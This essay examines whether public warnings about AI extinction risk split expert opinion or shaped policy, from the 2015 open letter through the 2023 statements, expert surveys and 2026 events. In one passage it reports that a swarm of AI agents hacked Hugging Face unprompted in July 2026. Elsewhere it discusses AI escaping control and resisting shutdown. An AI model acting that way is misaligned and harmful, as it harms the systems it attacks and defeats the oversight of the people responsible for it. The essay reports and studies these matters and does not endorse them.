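Within days, Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused journalists of lying about the letter. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, told the magazine that he and his colleagues wanted to calm the public and draw attention to nearer-term problems, such as a mortgage company's software invading an applicant's privacy without anyone intending it. He said an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence.

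The article described researchers who were extremely concerned about superintelligence as "the extreme minority" but gave no count. Its writer soon had to add that he had underplayed the institute's interest in the subject, after Musk promised it $10 million for research. He mocked reporters and famous outsiders but thought the letter was admirably even-handed, so at least one hostile critic distinguished the researchers from Musk.

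A year later, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that campaigns for faster innovation, made no such distinction. Its annual "Luddite Award", named after the English workers who smashed textile machines, went to whoever had done most to hold back technology. ITIF (2015) used guilt by association, putting "alarmists" about AI on a list of ten nominees with the Center for Food Safety, which it accused of fighting genetically improved food. ITIF (2016) announced that the alarmists had won with 27% of a public vote. In the announcement, the foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, complained that doomsday scenarios frighten policymakers and would reduce support for AI research.

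Atkinson's complaint only partly fits the argument against public outreach. He wanted to discredit the warnings because he expected officials to take them seriously, whereas the argument is that officials would dismiss them. The award is evidence of what one think tank and the people who voted in its poll thought, but not of what any ministry did. The Association for Computing Machinery is a large professional society, and a post on its Ubiquity blog, *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, called the award itself dumb.

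AI researchers had a more practical reason to dislike the publicity. Their field had been through "AI winters", when disappointed funders withdrew, and some feared that talk of danger would cause another or lead to regulation. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who is very worried about AI, reports that after he and a co-author wrote a paper about deliberately malicious AI, senior researchers contacted them because they were worried about how it might affect funding. He also suspects that sensational coverage gave many researchers a "Terminator-aversion", making them associate any mention of AI risk with Hollywood. That is plausible, but he offers no survey to support it.

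### Two surveys of experts

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in MIT Technology Review titled "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He complained about news coverage of long-term risks and blamed Bostrom's book for it. He also presented his own survey, in which the AAAI asked 193 of its fellows when they thought we would achieve superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) gives the answers of the 80 who replied.

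| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and so claimed that 92.5% of the fellows saw no threat in sight. Dafoe and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that he had not asked the fellows about a threat. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years", though he was one of the best-known people warning about the danger. He and Dafoe pointed out that Etzioni could as easily have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence would arrive. Bostrom had used a survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, which did ask about consequences. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15%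 chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

Dafoe and Russell were right about Etzioni's survey, because researchers' opinions about when something will happen don't show whether they think it is dangerous. But their own 15% figure is weaker than they made it sound. Only 29 of the hundred researchers answered, and the figure combines merely bad outcomes with human extinction, so a respondent who thought extinction almost impossible could still have counted among the worried. Although one survey came before Bostrom's book and the other after it, they can't show whether publicity changed anyone's mind, because they asked different people different questions. Later surveys asked about extinction directly.

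Etzioni had signed the 2015 letter, but it committed him only to research, so his article did not contradict it. He is still an example of an expert whom the publicity provoked into arguing against the people raising the alarm. His article quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. Etzioni apologised for the quotation, and his published response to Dafoe and Russell was conciliatory. All three agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

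### Karnofsky's warning

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a major priority, and warned that people trying to do good could easily do harm. He thought attempts to raise the profile of the risks had already contributed to inaccurate coverage, which could lead governments to regulate too early. Such regulation might slow down useful AI or drive research abroad, and AI researchers who opposed it might become hostile to any discussion of the risks. He already considered premature regulation "a live risk", and was interested in paying for credible analysis even if it only made the case against regulating for the foreseeable future.

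Inaccurate coverage undoubtedly occurred, but premature regulation had not arrived by the end of 2017, when no major government had restricted AI research for fear of a catastrophe. In October 2016, a White House report had concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy. However, Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, traced the warnings of Hawking, Musk and other prestigious non-specialists into government policy documents in the EU, Britain and the United States, and found AI experts largely absent from the debate. That resembles what Karnofsky feared, although mentioning a warning in a policy document does not create a binding rule.

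Karnofsky's inquiries gave him less reason to expect hostility from researchers. He and his colleagues asked 35 AI researchers for a conversation, looking especially for sceptics, and 25 had agreed when he wrote. They met fewer strong sceptics than expected, and most of the researchers seemed broadly supportive, though few had thought much about the subject. A few prominent people he suspected were highly sceptical declined to talk, so researchers overall were probably somewhat less supportive than those who took part.

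In 2017 Freitas-Groff replied to the case against outreach, arguing that only confrontational outreach would polarize people and that careful, friendly outreach need not. He added that good effects might outweigh some polarization and some poor explanations. The open letter was careful and friendly, and no political camps formed around it, as he would have predicted. But the "summoning the demon" remark was neither careful nor friendly, and it didn't divide the parties either. The climate research suggests a simpler explanation, that no party leader had yet made AI risk a cause. Freitas-Groff's reply also doesn't address Karnofsky's complaint about the press, since editors choose the headlines however politely researchers write.

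### Money and respectability

In *The AI Wars*, a review of 2015 on the Future of Life Institute's website, Conn (2015) says that few AI researchers were worried about safety when the year began. By December, most accepted that somebody should work on it, even if many still weren't worried themselves. At a symposium that month, Andrew Ng, the chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, compared fears about human-level AI to worrying about the difficulties of travel to the star system Alpha Centauri, but said he was glad that other people were studying the ethics of AI. Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory and another signatory of the 2015 letter, saw no reason why anyone would build an instinct for self-preservation into a machine.

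Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, reports a similar finding by the blogger Scott Alexander, who had read prominent researchers' public statements. He found that both "believers" and "sceptics" thought a few bright people should start on the problem and nobody should panic or ban AI research. Conn and Krakovna both wrote for the institute that had organised the letter, so they had an interest in reporting success. However, the AAAI's publication, *AI Magazine*, printed the letter that December under the names of Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015). LeCun attended when the institute held another private meeting at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, according to The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018).

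The agreement was that safety research was worth doing, a much weaker claim than that AI might kill everyone. But expert agreement on it seems to have grown while the subject was getting more publicity than ever before, which counts against the idea that publicity must divide experts.

It is harder to say that publicity caused the growth. The institute persuaded researchers largely at meetings closed to the press, as supporters of insider work would have done. AI was also improving quickly, and in March 2016 a DeepMind program beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. Publicity is more likely to have brought in some of the money. Musk, the loudest publicist, provided most of the money for the institute's research grants, and many strong academics applied for them, according to Karnofsky, whose own organisation helped fund them. Conn also lists $15 million for a new research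 centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and $1 billion for OpenAI.

### The founding of OpenAI

The $1 billion for OpenAI is the most awkward item on that list. Altman, Musk and others launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory to build advanced AI safely, but it became one of the leading companies in the race to build AGI. If the warnings inspired its founding, they may have made the danger arrive sooner.

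Altman (2015), in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic and explained how a machine might wipe out humanity without any ill will, by using resources that people need. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first, and asked whether Altman's investment firm should start a "Manhattan Project" for AI. An essay on the Future of Life Institute's website objected that OpenAI's founders were worrying about who would use superhuman AI when they had no reason to assume that anyone could control it.

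In February 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligent AI for years, had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been "critical in the decision to start openai" (reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023). Altman was partly teasing an opponent, but there is other evidence for the DeepMind claim. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) describes how Yudkowsky helped connect the company with the investor Peter Thiel.

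Musk gave a different account in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He traced OpenAI's founding to a private argument in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above that of AI, as Fortune (2026) reports. Musk had an interest in presenting himself as humanity's defender, but his claim that Google then had all the money, computers and talent for AI, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), was only mildly exaggerated. Google had bought DeepMind in January 2014, months before Bostrom's book came out, so a well-funded attempt to build AGI would have gone ahead without OpenAI, though perhaps with less competition.

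Publicity probably helped inspire OpenAI, since Bostrom's book reached Altman at the right moment. But Thiel's investment in DeepMind and Musk's quarrel with Page both grew out of private conversations. An adviser who privately tells a billionaire or a defence minister how powerful AI could become risks encouraging them to build it, just as the author of a best-seller does. The Manhattan Project also owed something to a private warning. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, telling President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the United States went on to build one first.

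## The public statements of 2023 and 2026 and the opinions of AI researchers

By 2023 the best-known people warning about AI included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the methods behind modern AI. If public warnings split experts, researchers' opinions should have moved further apart after that year. This can be checked because one team surveyed AI researchers shortly before and shortly after the 2023 warnings.

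### Two statements in nine weeks

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much more capable model, GPT-4, the following March. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the mild open letter of 2015, published a far bolder one, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories could not agree on this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and other AI research could continue. The signatories also wanted governments to set up AI regulators, track large stocks of computing power, make developers liable for harm and pay for safety research.

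The letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) announced the support of Bengio, its founder, and The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?* also lists Musk, Russell and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the signatories. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. No company paused, and Musk started his own AI company that year.

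On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, took nearly the opposite approach. Its one-sentence statement, which appears in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported more than 350 signatories in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement did not commit these company leaders to anything. CIO Dive noted that nobody from Amazon or its partner Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had signed.

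In an introduction quoted in Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*, the organisers explained that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. They hoped the list of names would show experts how many others took those risks seriously. They were trying to reveal existing agreement as well as create more.

### Objections from within AI

Many of the sharpest critics distrusted AI companies as much as campaigners did. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Vice that the May statement looked like "a media stunt". She thought talk of extinction made the companies' products seem more powerful than they were and distracted people from biased systems, surveillance and exploited workers. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, also thought the statement misdirected attention away from questions such as whether companies had permission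 to use people's data. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quotes the historian Émile Torres, who said the signatories would never sign a similar document about the harm AI companies were already doing.

The pause letter's first footnote cited a paper on the dangers of large language models by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. The four rejected the letter within days, and wanted the industry to face stricter rules on present harms. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, objected because he thought the danger was imaginary, and he signed neither document.

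Publicity did lead experts to argue in front of journalists. But researchers who studied present harms had already disagreed for some years with those who studied extinction risk, and LeCun had dismissed the danger since at least 2015. The documents gave them something new to disagree about but do not seem to have changed these critics' minds.

### What governments did next

The statements came just before the busiest period of AI policymaking until then, so campaigners often credit them with all of it, although some of the work had begun earlier.

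| Measure | Before the pause letter | After it | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce on advanced AI | Ministers announced it in mid-March 2023 | £100 million in April, a chairman in June | Became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute |
| Summit at Bletchley Park | No public plan | Announced in June, held in November | Later summits gave safety less attention |
| US executive order | Voluntary federal guidance on AI risks | Biden signed it in October | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
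| EU rules on general-purpose models | National governments proposed some in December 2022 | Parliament's version in June, final deal in December | Applied from August 2025 |

Politicians' responses are the best evidence that the statements mattered. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act published a reply to the pause letter. They found parts of the letter alarmist but shared some of its concerns, promised rules for powerful general-purpose models and asked world leaders to hold a summit. The day after the May statement, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, told the public that his government was looking at the matter very carefully. He announced the Bletchley summit a week later. In September the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the May statement in her annual address.

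None of these politicians grouped the campaigners with opponents of GM food. Sunak's government even appointed one campaigner, Ian Hogarth, as the taskforce's chairman in June. Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, had published a newspaper essay in April urging a slowdown in the race to build "God-like AI".

The summit is therefore the measure that public statements most plausibly helped to cause, although Sunak had also met privately with the heads of the three leading companies a few days before the May statement. The statements had less to do with the British taskforce, which ministers had already announced, or with the decision to cover general-purpose models in the EU's act, though they may have made the rules for those models stricter. One grant-maker in AI policy, speaking personally, thought the pause letter had made other groups' private conversations with Brussels policymakers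 more productive by giving the policymakers background.

Specialists supplied the technical content. The US order required companies to report safety tests on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the EU's stricter duties start at 10^25. Neither figure appears in the letters. The order's requirement to report large computing clusters resembles the pause letter's request that governments track computing power, but policy researchers had been proposing that for years. Public pressure for action and expert drafting seem to have worked together here, much as Elmore would like.

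Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, thinks the publicity made policy worse. He argues that AI executives talked about extinction to draw politicians away from documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes, and he points out that von der Leyen praised the companies' voluntary rules moments after repeating the May statement. He is right that the companies preferred those rules, but he wrongly credits the statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. A non-profit organised it, and many academics with no product to protect signed it. The US and EU rules also fit his account poorly. According to the journalism magazine CJR, the US order covered fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation as well as national security, and the EU kept its rules on risky present-day uses of AI. The Commission proposed delaying some of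 those rules only in November 2025, more than two years after von der Leyen's speech.

The American gains were the least durable. Trump could revoke Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office because Congress had never voted on it. After he won the 2024 election, the newsletter Transformer relayed a report that a Senate framework for AI legislation was "likely dead". In Europe, where lawmakers had passed a statute, the duties on general-purpose models survived long enough to take effect. Whether the rules lasted depended at least as much on how governments had made them as on how much publicity came first.

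### A warning about crying wolf

In June 2023, when the campaign seemed to be winning, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned other people worried about AI that they might have succeeded too early. The public was hearing that the danger was urgent, but he thought AI that could threaten humanity was probably more than ten years away. He did not rule out an earlier date. If nothing catastrophic had happened by 2028, he wrote, the alarm of 2023 would look silly, as *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report about the exhaustion of natural resources, now does to many people. Politicians who had staked their reputations on the warnings would be embarrassed just as the real danger was approaching.

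Ó hÉigeartaigh did not think the outreach had been a mistake. He advised campaigners to say plainly that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive, and not to mistake a list of famous names for the whole profession's opinion. He also wanted them to cooperate with researchers who studied present harms, and who might well end up looking right. Some readers replied that AI would keep improving so visibly that nobody would accuse the campaigners of raising a false alarm. Another reader thought that useful products would make people feel safe, and so less willing to believe in a disaster that hadn't happened.

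A retreat came well before 2028. At the Paris summit of February 2025, the US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. By the middle of that year, Altman was describing the technology's progress as gradual and manageable, according to Business Standard's *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*. Politicians talked about economic growth and competition with China, and did not usually say they had lost interest because the predictions had failed.

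*Is AI an existential threat?*, a Moneycontrol column from June 2023, argued that the more people described AI as powerful enough to cause extinction, the more national security officials would take charge of the subject, and that they would want their own country to have the strongest systems. The US government has indeed come to treat AI largely as a contest with China. But it had already restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, so warnings about extinction can't fully explain this approach.

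The calm decade that Ó hÉigeartaigh feared has not happened. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face without being told to. Several companies disclosed similar incidents, which made the older warnings look less foolish.

His worry has returned, this time about a nearer date. After a November 2026 report on how fast AI was speeding up its own development, some forecasters expected machines to surpass human control as early as 2027. In *AI #194*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that if 2027 passes quietly, opponents will call those forecasters discredited and try to dismiss every concern about AI safety. He replies that a forecaster who gives an event a real chance has not failed when it doesn't happen. That is correct, but few voters remember the probabilities that forecasters gave.

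### What the surveys found

The most useful surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that asked AI researchers almost the same questions three times. It invited people who had recently published at major conferences, rather than relying on volunteers who already cared about the subject. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) ran from June to August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the next survey, which ran in the autumn of 2023, after both of that year's public statements.

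Researchers had to imagine that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then split 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

| Survey | Researchers who took part | Response rate | Median probability of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
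| 2023 | 2,778 | about 15% | 5% |

Two famous public statements and a year of news coverage about extinction did not change how worried the median researcher was. Researchers already disagreed widely in 2022, when 48% gave an extremely bad result at least a 10% chance and a quarter gave it no chance. In 2023, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. These figures show no sign that researchers became more polarized.

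Opinion did shift on two other matters. The share of researchers who thought society should give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Agreement therefore grew in the years after the first wave of publicity, and the second wave added almost nothing. Researchers also changed their estimate of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task. It moved only from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022, but then to 2047 in the year to autumn 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 are a much more likely cause of this last shift than the open letters, because they showed researchers what AI could now do.

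Grace and colleagues also found that AI researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, which was the question the pause letter raised. The broad agreement on funding research evidently did not extend to slowing AI progress.

There are several reasons to treat the 5% as a rough figure. Five in six researchers did not reply in 2022 and 2023, and they may differ from those who did. The 2023 survey also covered six publication venues instead of two, although Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference to opinion. The answers depended heavily on wording. In both years, one group of researchers gave a median of 5% for AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Another group gave 10% for the same disaster resulting from a failure to control AI, even though the more specific event can't be more likely than the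 general one. Answers about timing were just as unstable. When the 2023 survey asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the date moved from 2047 to 2116.

Small probabilities are especially hard to report. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, asking for the risk of human extinction as "1 in X" instead of as a percentage changed the median answer by a factor of about 750,000. A researcher who writes "5%" may mean little more than "unlikely, but not ridiculous". The median could therefore stay the same even if researchers began to take the danger more or less seriously.

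Survey results also depend on who is asked. In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and Vincent Müller questioned four groups for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. The most-cited researchers gave an average 8% chance of an existential catastrophe once human-level AI existed, while people who attended conferences on such AI gave 24%. That gap is far larger than any change in the AI Impacts medians. Another survey, in 2019, found a median below 5%, but many of the questions had been reworded, so it can't show that opinion dipped.

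The newer evidence is more limited. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, 78% of whom agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts fell into two broad groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent that might escape control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful to systems with very different goals. The people least familiar with such ideas were the least concerned.

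The survey's writer concludes that clearer explanations of the basic concepts would help, which would favour outreach to researchers. But the causation could run the other way, because someone who thinks the danger is absurd has little reason to read about it. Nobody put the same questions to a similar sample before 2023, so the survey can't show whether the split between the two groups is new. The Forecasting Research Institute has also begun surveying a panel of experts repeatedly, but its early results mainly concern how fast AI will improve, not how dangerous it will be.

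On the best available evidence, the publicity of 2023 barely changed expert opinion on extinction risk. That counts against both the fear that taking the subject to the public would divide AI researchers and the hope that famous signatories would persuade them. No published survey in this series covers the much greater publicity of autumn 2026.

### Resignations and a slowdown

Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026). Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years helping to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* says the post got more than 170 million views within days. It also quotes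 Coxon, who attributed the attention to the cyberattacks people had seen in the previous two months.

Coxon left before he owned any of the shares Anthropic had promised him, so it is hard to accuse him of promoting the company. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports, however, that in his four months there he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, and that he mainly feared what the pressure to win would lead it to do.

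A number of Coxon's former colleagues publicly agreed with his alarming message rather than distancing themselves from him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI pursue the goals people intend (alignment), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade above 10%, though he did not think current models could do it. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* collected similar statements from staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

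The researchers who replied were probably among the most worried, and nobody counted those who disagreed and said nothing. But Coxon had also claimed, in posts quoted by International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, that many executives and senior researchers express fear privately and use milder words with the press. The replies fit that claim, and they gave other researchers the kind of information the organisers of the May 2023 statement had wanted to spread.

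Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development and independent auditors inside AI companies. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all said they agreed that development should slow down. The Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт reports that forty-two members of the Royal Society had also called for emergency measures in an open letter. The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology* reports that Trump dismissed the warnings as "hoaxes", while von der Leyen offered to invite the largest laboratories for talks on pacing their work.

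Opponents attacked the companies' motives. Huang and Isaac quote David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*. He told the companies to stop pretending to be acting purely out of altruism. In August he had already accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", according to Fortune, meaning that Anthropic wanted rules so demanding that only it could easily follow them. The charge is harder to make against academics or against someone who has given up his shares. But warnings from companies let opponents present a safety rule as a business strategy, a kind of guilt by association unrelated to GM food.

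### Stay, leave or stop

The people who agreed with Coxon about the danger disagreed about what to do. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) asks for stricter reporting of accidents and near-misses, and for outside assessments of whether companies meet minimum safety standards. He thinks even holding AI progress to its present speed could be a success. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express in *The AI safety debate* that regulation was not enough and that the world needed an immediate and indefinite moratorium on the most advanced AI.

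On 8 October Bengio (2026) asked researchers who put safety first to leave the leading companies. He addressed them as people he had trained or who had built on his work, and admitted that he had once dismissed colleagues' warnings because he wanted to continue his research. He wrote that ChatGPT, rather than a campaign, made it impossible to keep dismissing them. He accepted that employees have real reasons to stay, such as access to information that outsiders lack, but argued that safety teams are not slowing the race enough to justify contributing to it.

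If worried employees followed Bengio's advice and left, their company would have fewer people likely to notice a danger or speak about it. Coxon could report what Anthropic's staff feared because he had worked with them. Bengio also has a stake in where researchers work, since he runs LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safer AI and needs researchers. He may still be right, because if the worried employees who stay can't stop a dangerous project, their main effect may be to make the company look careful.

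On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, CAIS released the MisAnthropic Statement. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) quotes the statement's main charge, that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The signatories complained that Anthropic warned about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. They also accused the company of lobbying for rules that suited it and weakening its safety promises. Anthropic had indeed dropped a commitment in February to pause on its own if its safety measures were inadequate.

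Dario Amodei signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk in May 2023. By late November 2026, the center had collected more than 1,000 signatures against his company, Anthropic, according to its newsletter *AISN #86*. Anthropic's share sale still went ahead and raised over $81 billion, the most any company has raised in a share sale.

The new list is weaker evidence of expert agreement than its length suggests. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) names the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development, among the signatories. Supporters of faster development can object to Anthropic's lobbying without fearing extinction. Anthropic's defenders also have a case. In October, Amodei had answered earlier criticism from Nathan Calvin, of the youth group Encode, by listing costly decisions the company had made, including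 delaying the release of a powerful model and clashing with the US defence department over how it could use Anthropic's systems. Mowshowitz reproduces Amodei's list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

CAIS argues in its newsletter that safety groups had mostly avoided criticising Anthropic until then because researchers fear losing grants and jobs. It says the company's leaders built most of the field and are "roughly its sole funder". The funding claim is exaggerated, given the large sums that Open Philanthropy has spent. But the worry about independence is reasonable, because Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which are now worth a great deal. A field that depends on one company's owners could appear to agree when some of its members are just being careful about what they say.

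This disagreement predates the public statements. Amodei and others founded Anthropic in 2021 after falling out with OpenAI's leaders over safety, and advocates have argued since then about whether to back the most responsible developer or try to stop them all. Amodei and his later critics could all sign the May 2023 sentence because it didn't specify what anyone should do, but a statement about one company forces people to take sides. Campaigners who ask for something specific enough to become policy are likely to lose the support of some people who share their fear.

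Their opponents have noticed this disagreement. On the day of the share sale, Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* divided the people worried about AI into "Anthropic loyalists" and a "shutdown faction", and accused both of wanting to control everyone else. Hubinger, Coxon and Bengio still agree that AI could kill everyone, so the surveys' question about expert consensus would not detect this dispute. A lawmaker would still encounter it, because one expert who accepts the danger will recommend auditors and another a moratorium, and the lawmaker can choose whichever requires less of the companies.

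## Briefing officials and lawmakers in Britain and France

Supporters of insider work argue that officials make technical policy with advice from experts. Two small organisations have recently been trying to give that advice. ControlAI, in London, mostly briefs elected lawmakers. It tells them that AI could cause human extinction and asks them to say so in public. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), in Paris, mostly writes private memos for a handful of people who advise ministers or work in international bodies.

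### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began asking for meetings in late 2024. It briefs lawmakers and then asks them to sign a short statement. The statement repeats the May 2023 warning about extinction and adds that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. It also calls on the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems.

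Leticia García Martínez leads the briefings. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she recalls showing the statement to several MPs and staff, who all told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026 more than 100 lawmakers had signed. The first ten took the most work, because signing felt riskier when hardly anyone else had. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing her to their colleagues. She says the message then spread faster and faster, but ControlAI gained signatures more slowly than in its first year, passing 100 around the end of 2025 and having 125 in May 2026.

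García Martínez had expected Labour and Conservative politicians to react differently. Her impression was that party mattered less than a lawmaker's experience, such as a background in computing or work on other problems that need cooperation, like the environment. Lawmakers from all the main parties have signed, so the campaign has not yet caused the kind of party split that climate change caused in the United States.

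### How the sign-ups compare with other campaigns

In 2026 the forum user lgonza and a co-author published an evaluation of the campaign. They disclose that they both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some of ControlAI's staff founded. They also disclose that ControlAI commented on a draft.

By 5 May 2026, ControlAI reportedly had 125 signatories after more than 160 meetings. Of these, 93 were MPs or members of the House of Lords, in almost equal numbers, and 32 were members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Just under half of the politicians who took a meeting and didn't already support the campaign went on to sign. Others signed by email or before their meeting had properly begun. Politicians who accept a meeting about AI are probably more interested in it than those who don't, so the rest of Parliament would be harder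 to persuade.

The evaluators compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and called it one of the fastest they had found. The table shows the four campaigns for which they give both a number of MPs and a time period, with a yearly average calculated from those figures.

| Campaign | MPs who signed or joined | Period | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 months | 35 |
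| Zero Hour (a climate and nature bill) | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 |
| People's Pledge (an EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (a climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 9 |

By this measure, ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than the People's Pledge and the Big Ask. It looks faster in the evaluation because the evaluators also count peers and members of the devolved legislatures, who make up nearly two thirds of its supporters. They also start counting in December 2024, although García Martínez dates her first briefings to September 2024.

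The yearly average is unfair to ControlAI in other ways. The Big Ask's 412 MPs signed an early day motion, a parliamentary petition that is very easy for an MP to support. The People's Pledge began when 61% of the public already wanted a referendum. According to the evaluators, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI when ControlAI started. About three people working on British lawmakers persuaded dozens of MPs to follow him, which is impressive, though not a record.

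The evaluators think direct briefings work better than mobilising voters. Greenpeace knocked on 50,000 doors before the 2024 election and collected 223,737 pledges from voters, but its campaign produced only about 10,000 emails to candidates. ControlAI's subscribers in Britain have sent a similar number of emails to politicians, and the evaluators credit these with five to ten signatures. García Martínez gives the emails more credit because she thinks they made MPs notice the subject.

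However, the two campaigns in the table with the biggest results relied on public pressure. Friends of the Earth got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and 18 months after the campaign began, the government announced the bill that became the Climate Change Act 2008. The People's Pledge contributed to the decision to hold a referendum on leaving the EU. Neither campaign achieved its result alone, and the evaluators say ControlAI has achieved nothing on the same scale.

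### From signatures to a bill

The evaluators recommend giving ControlAI more money, but they measured signatures on a statement that calls only for "binding regulation" without saying what it should require. Most signatories are also not in a position to write that regulation. British ministers decide most of what Parliament passes, and they can't easily sign a campaign's statement while their government has no policy on the subject.

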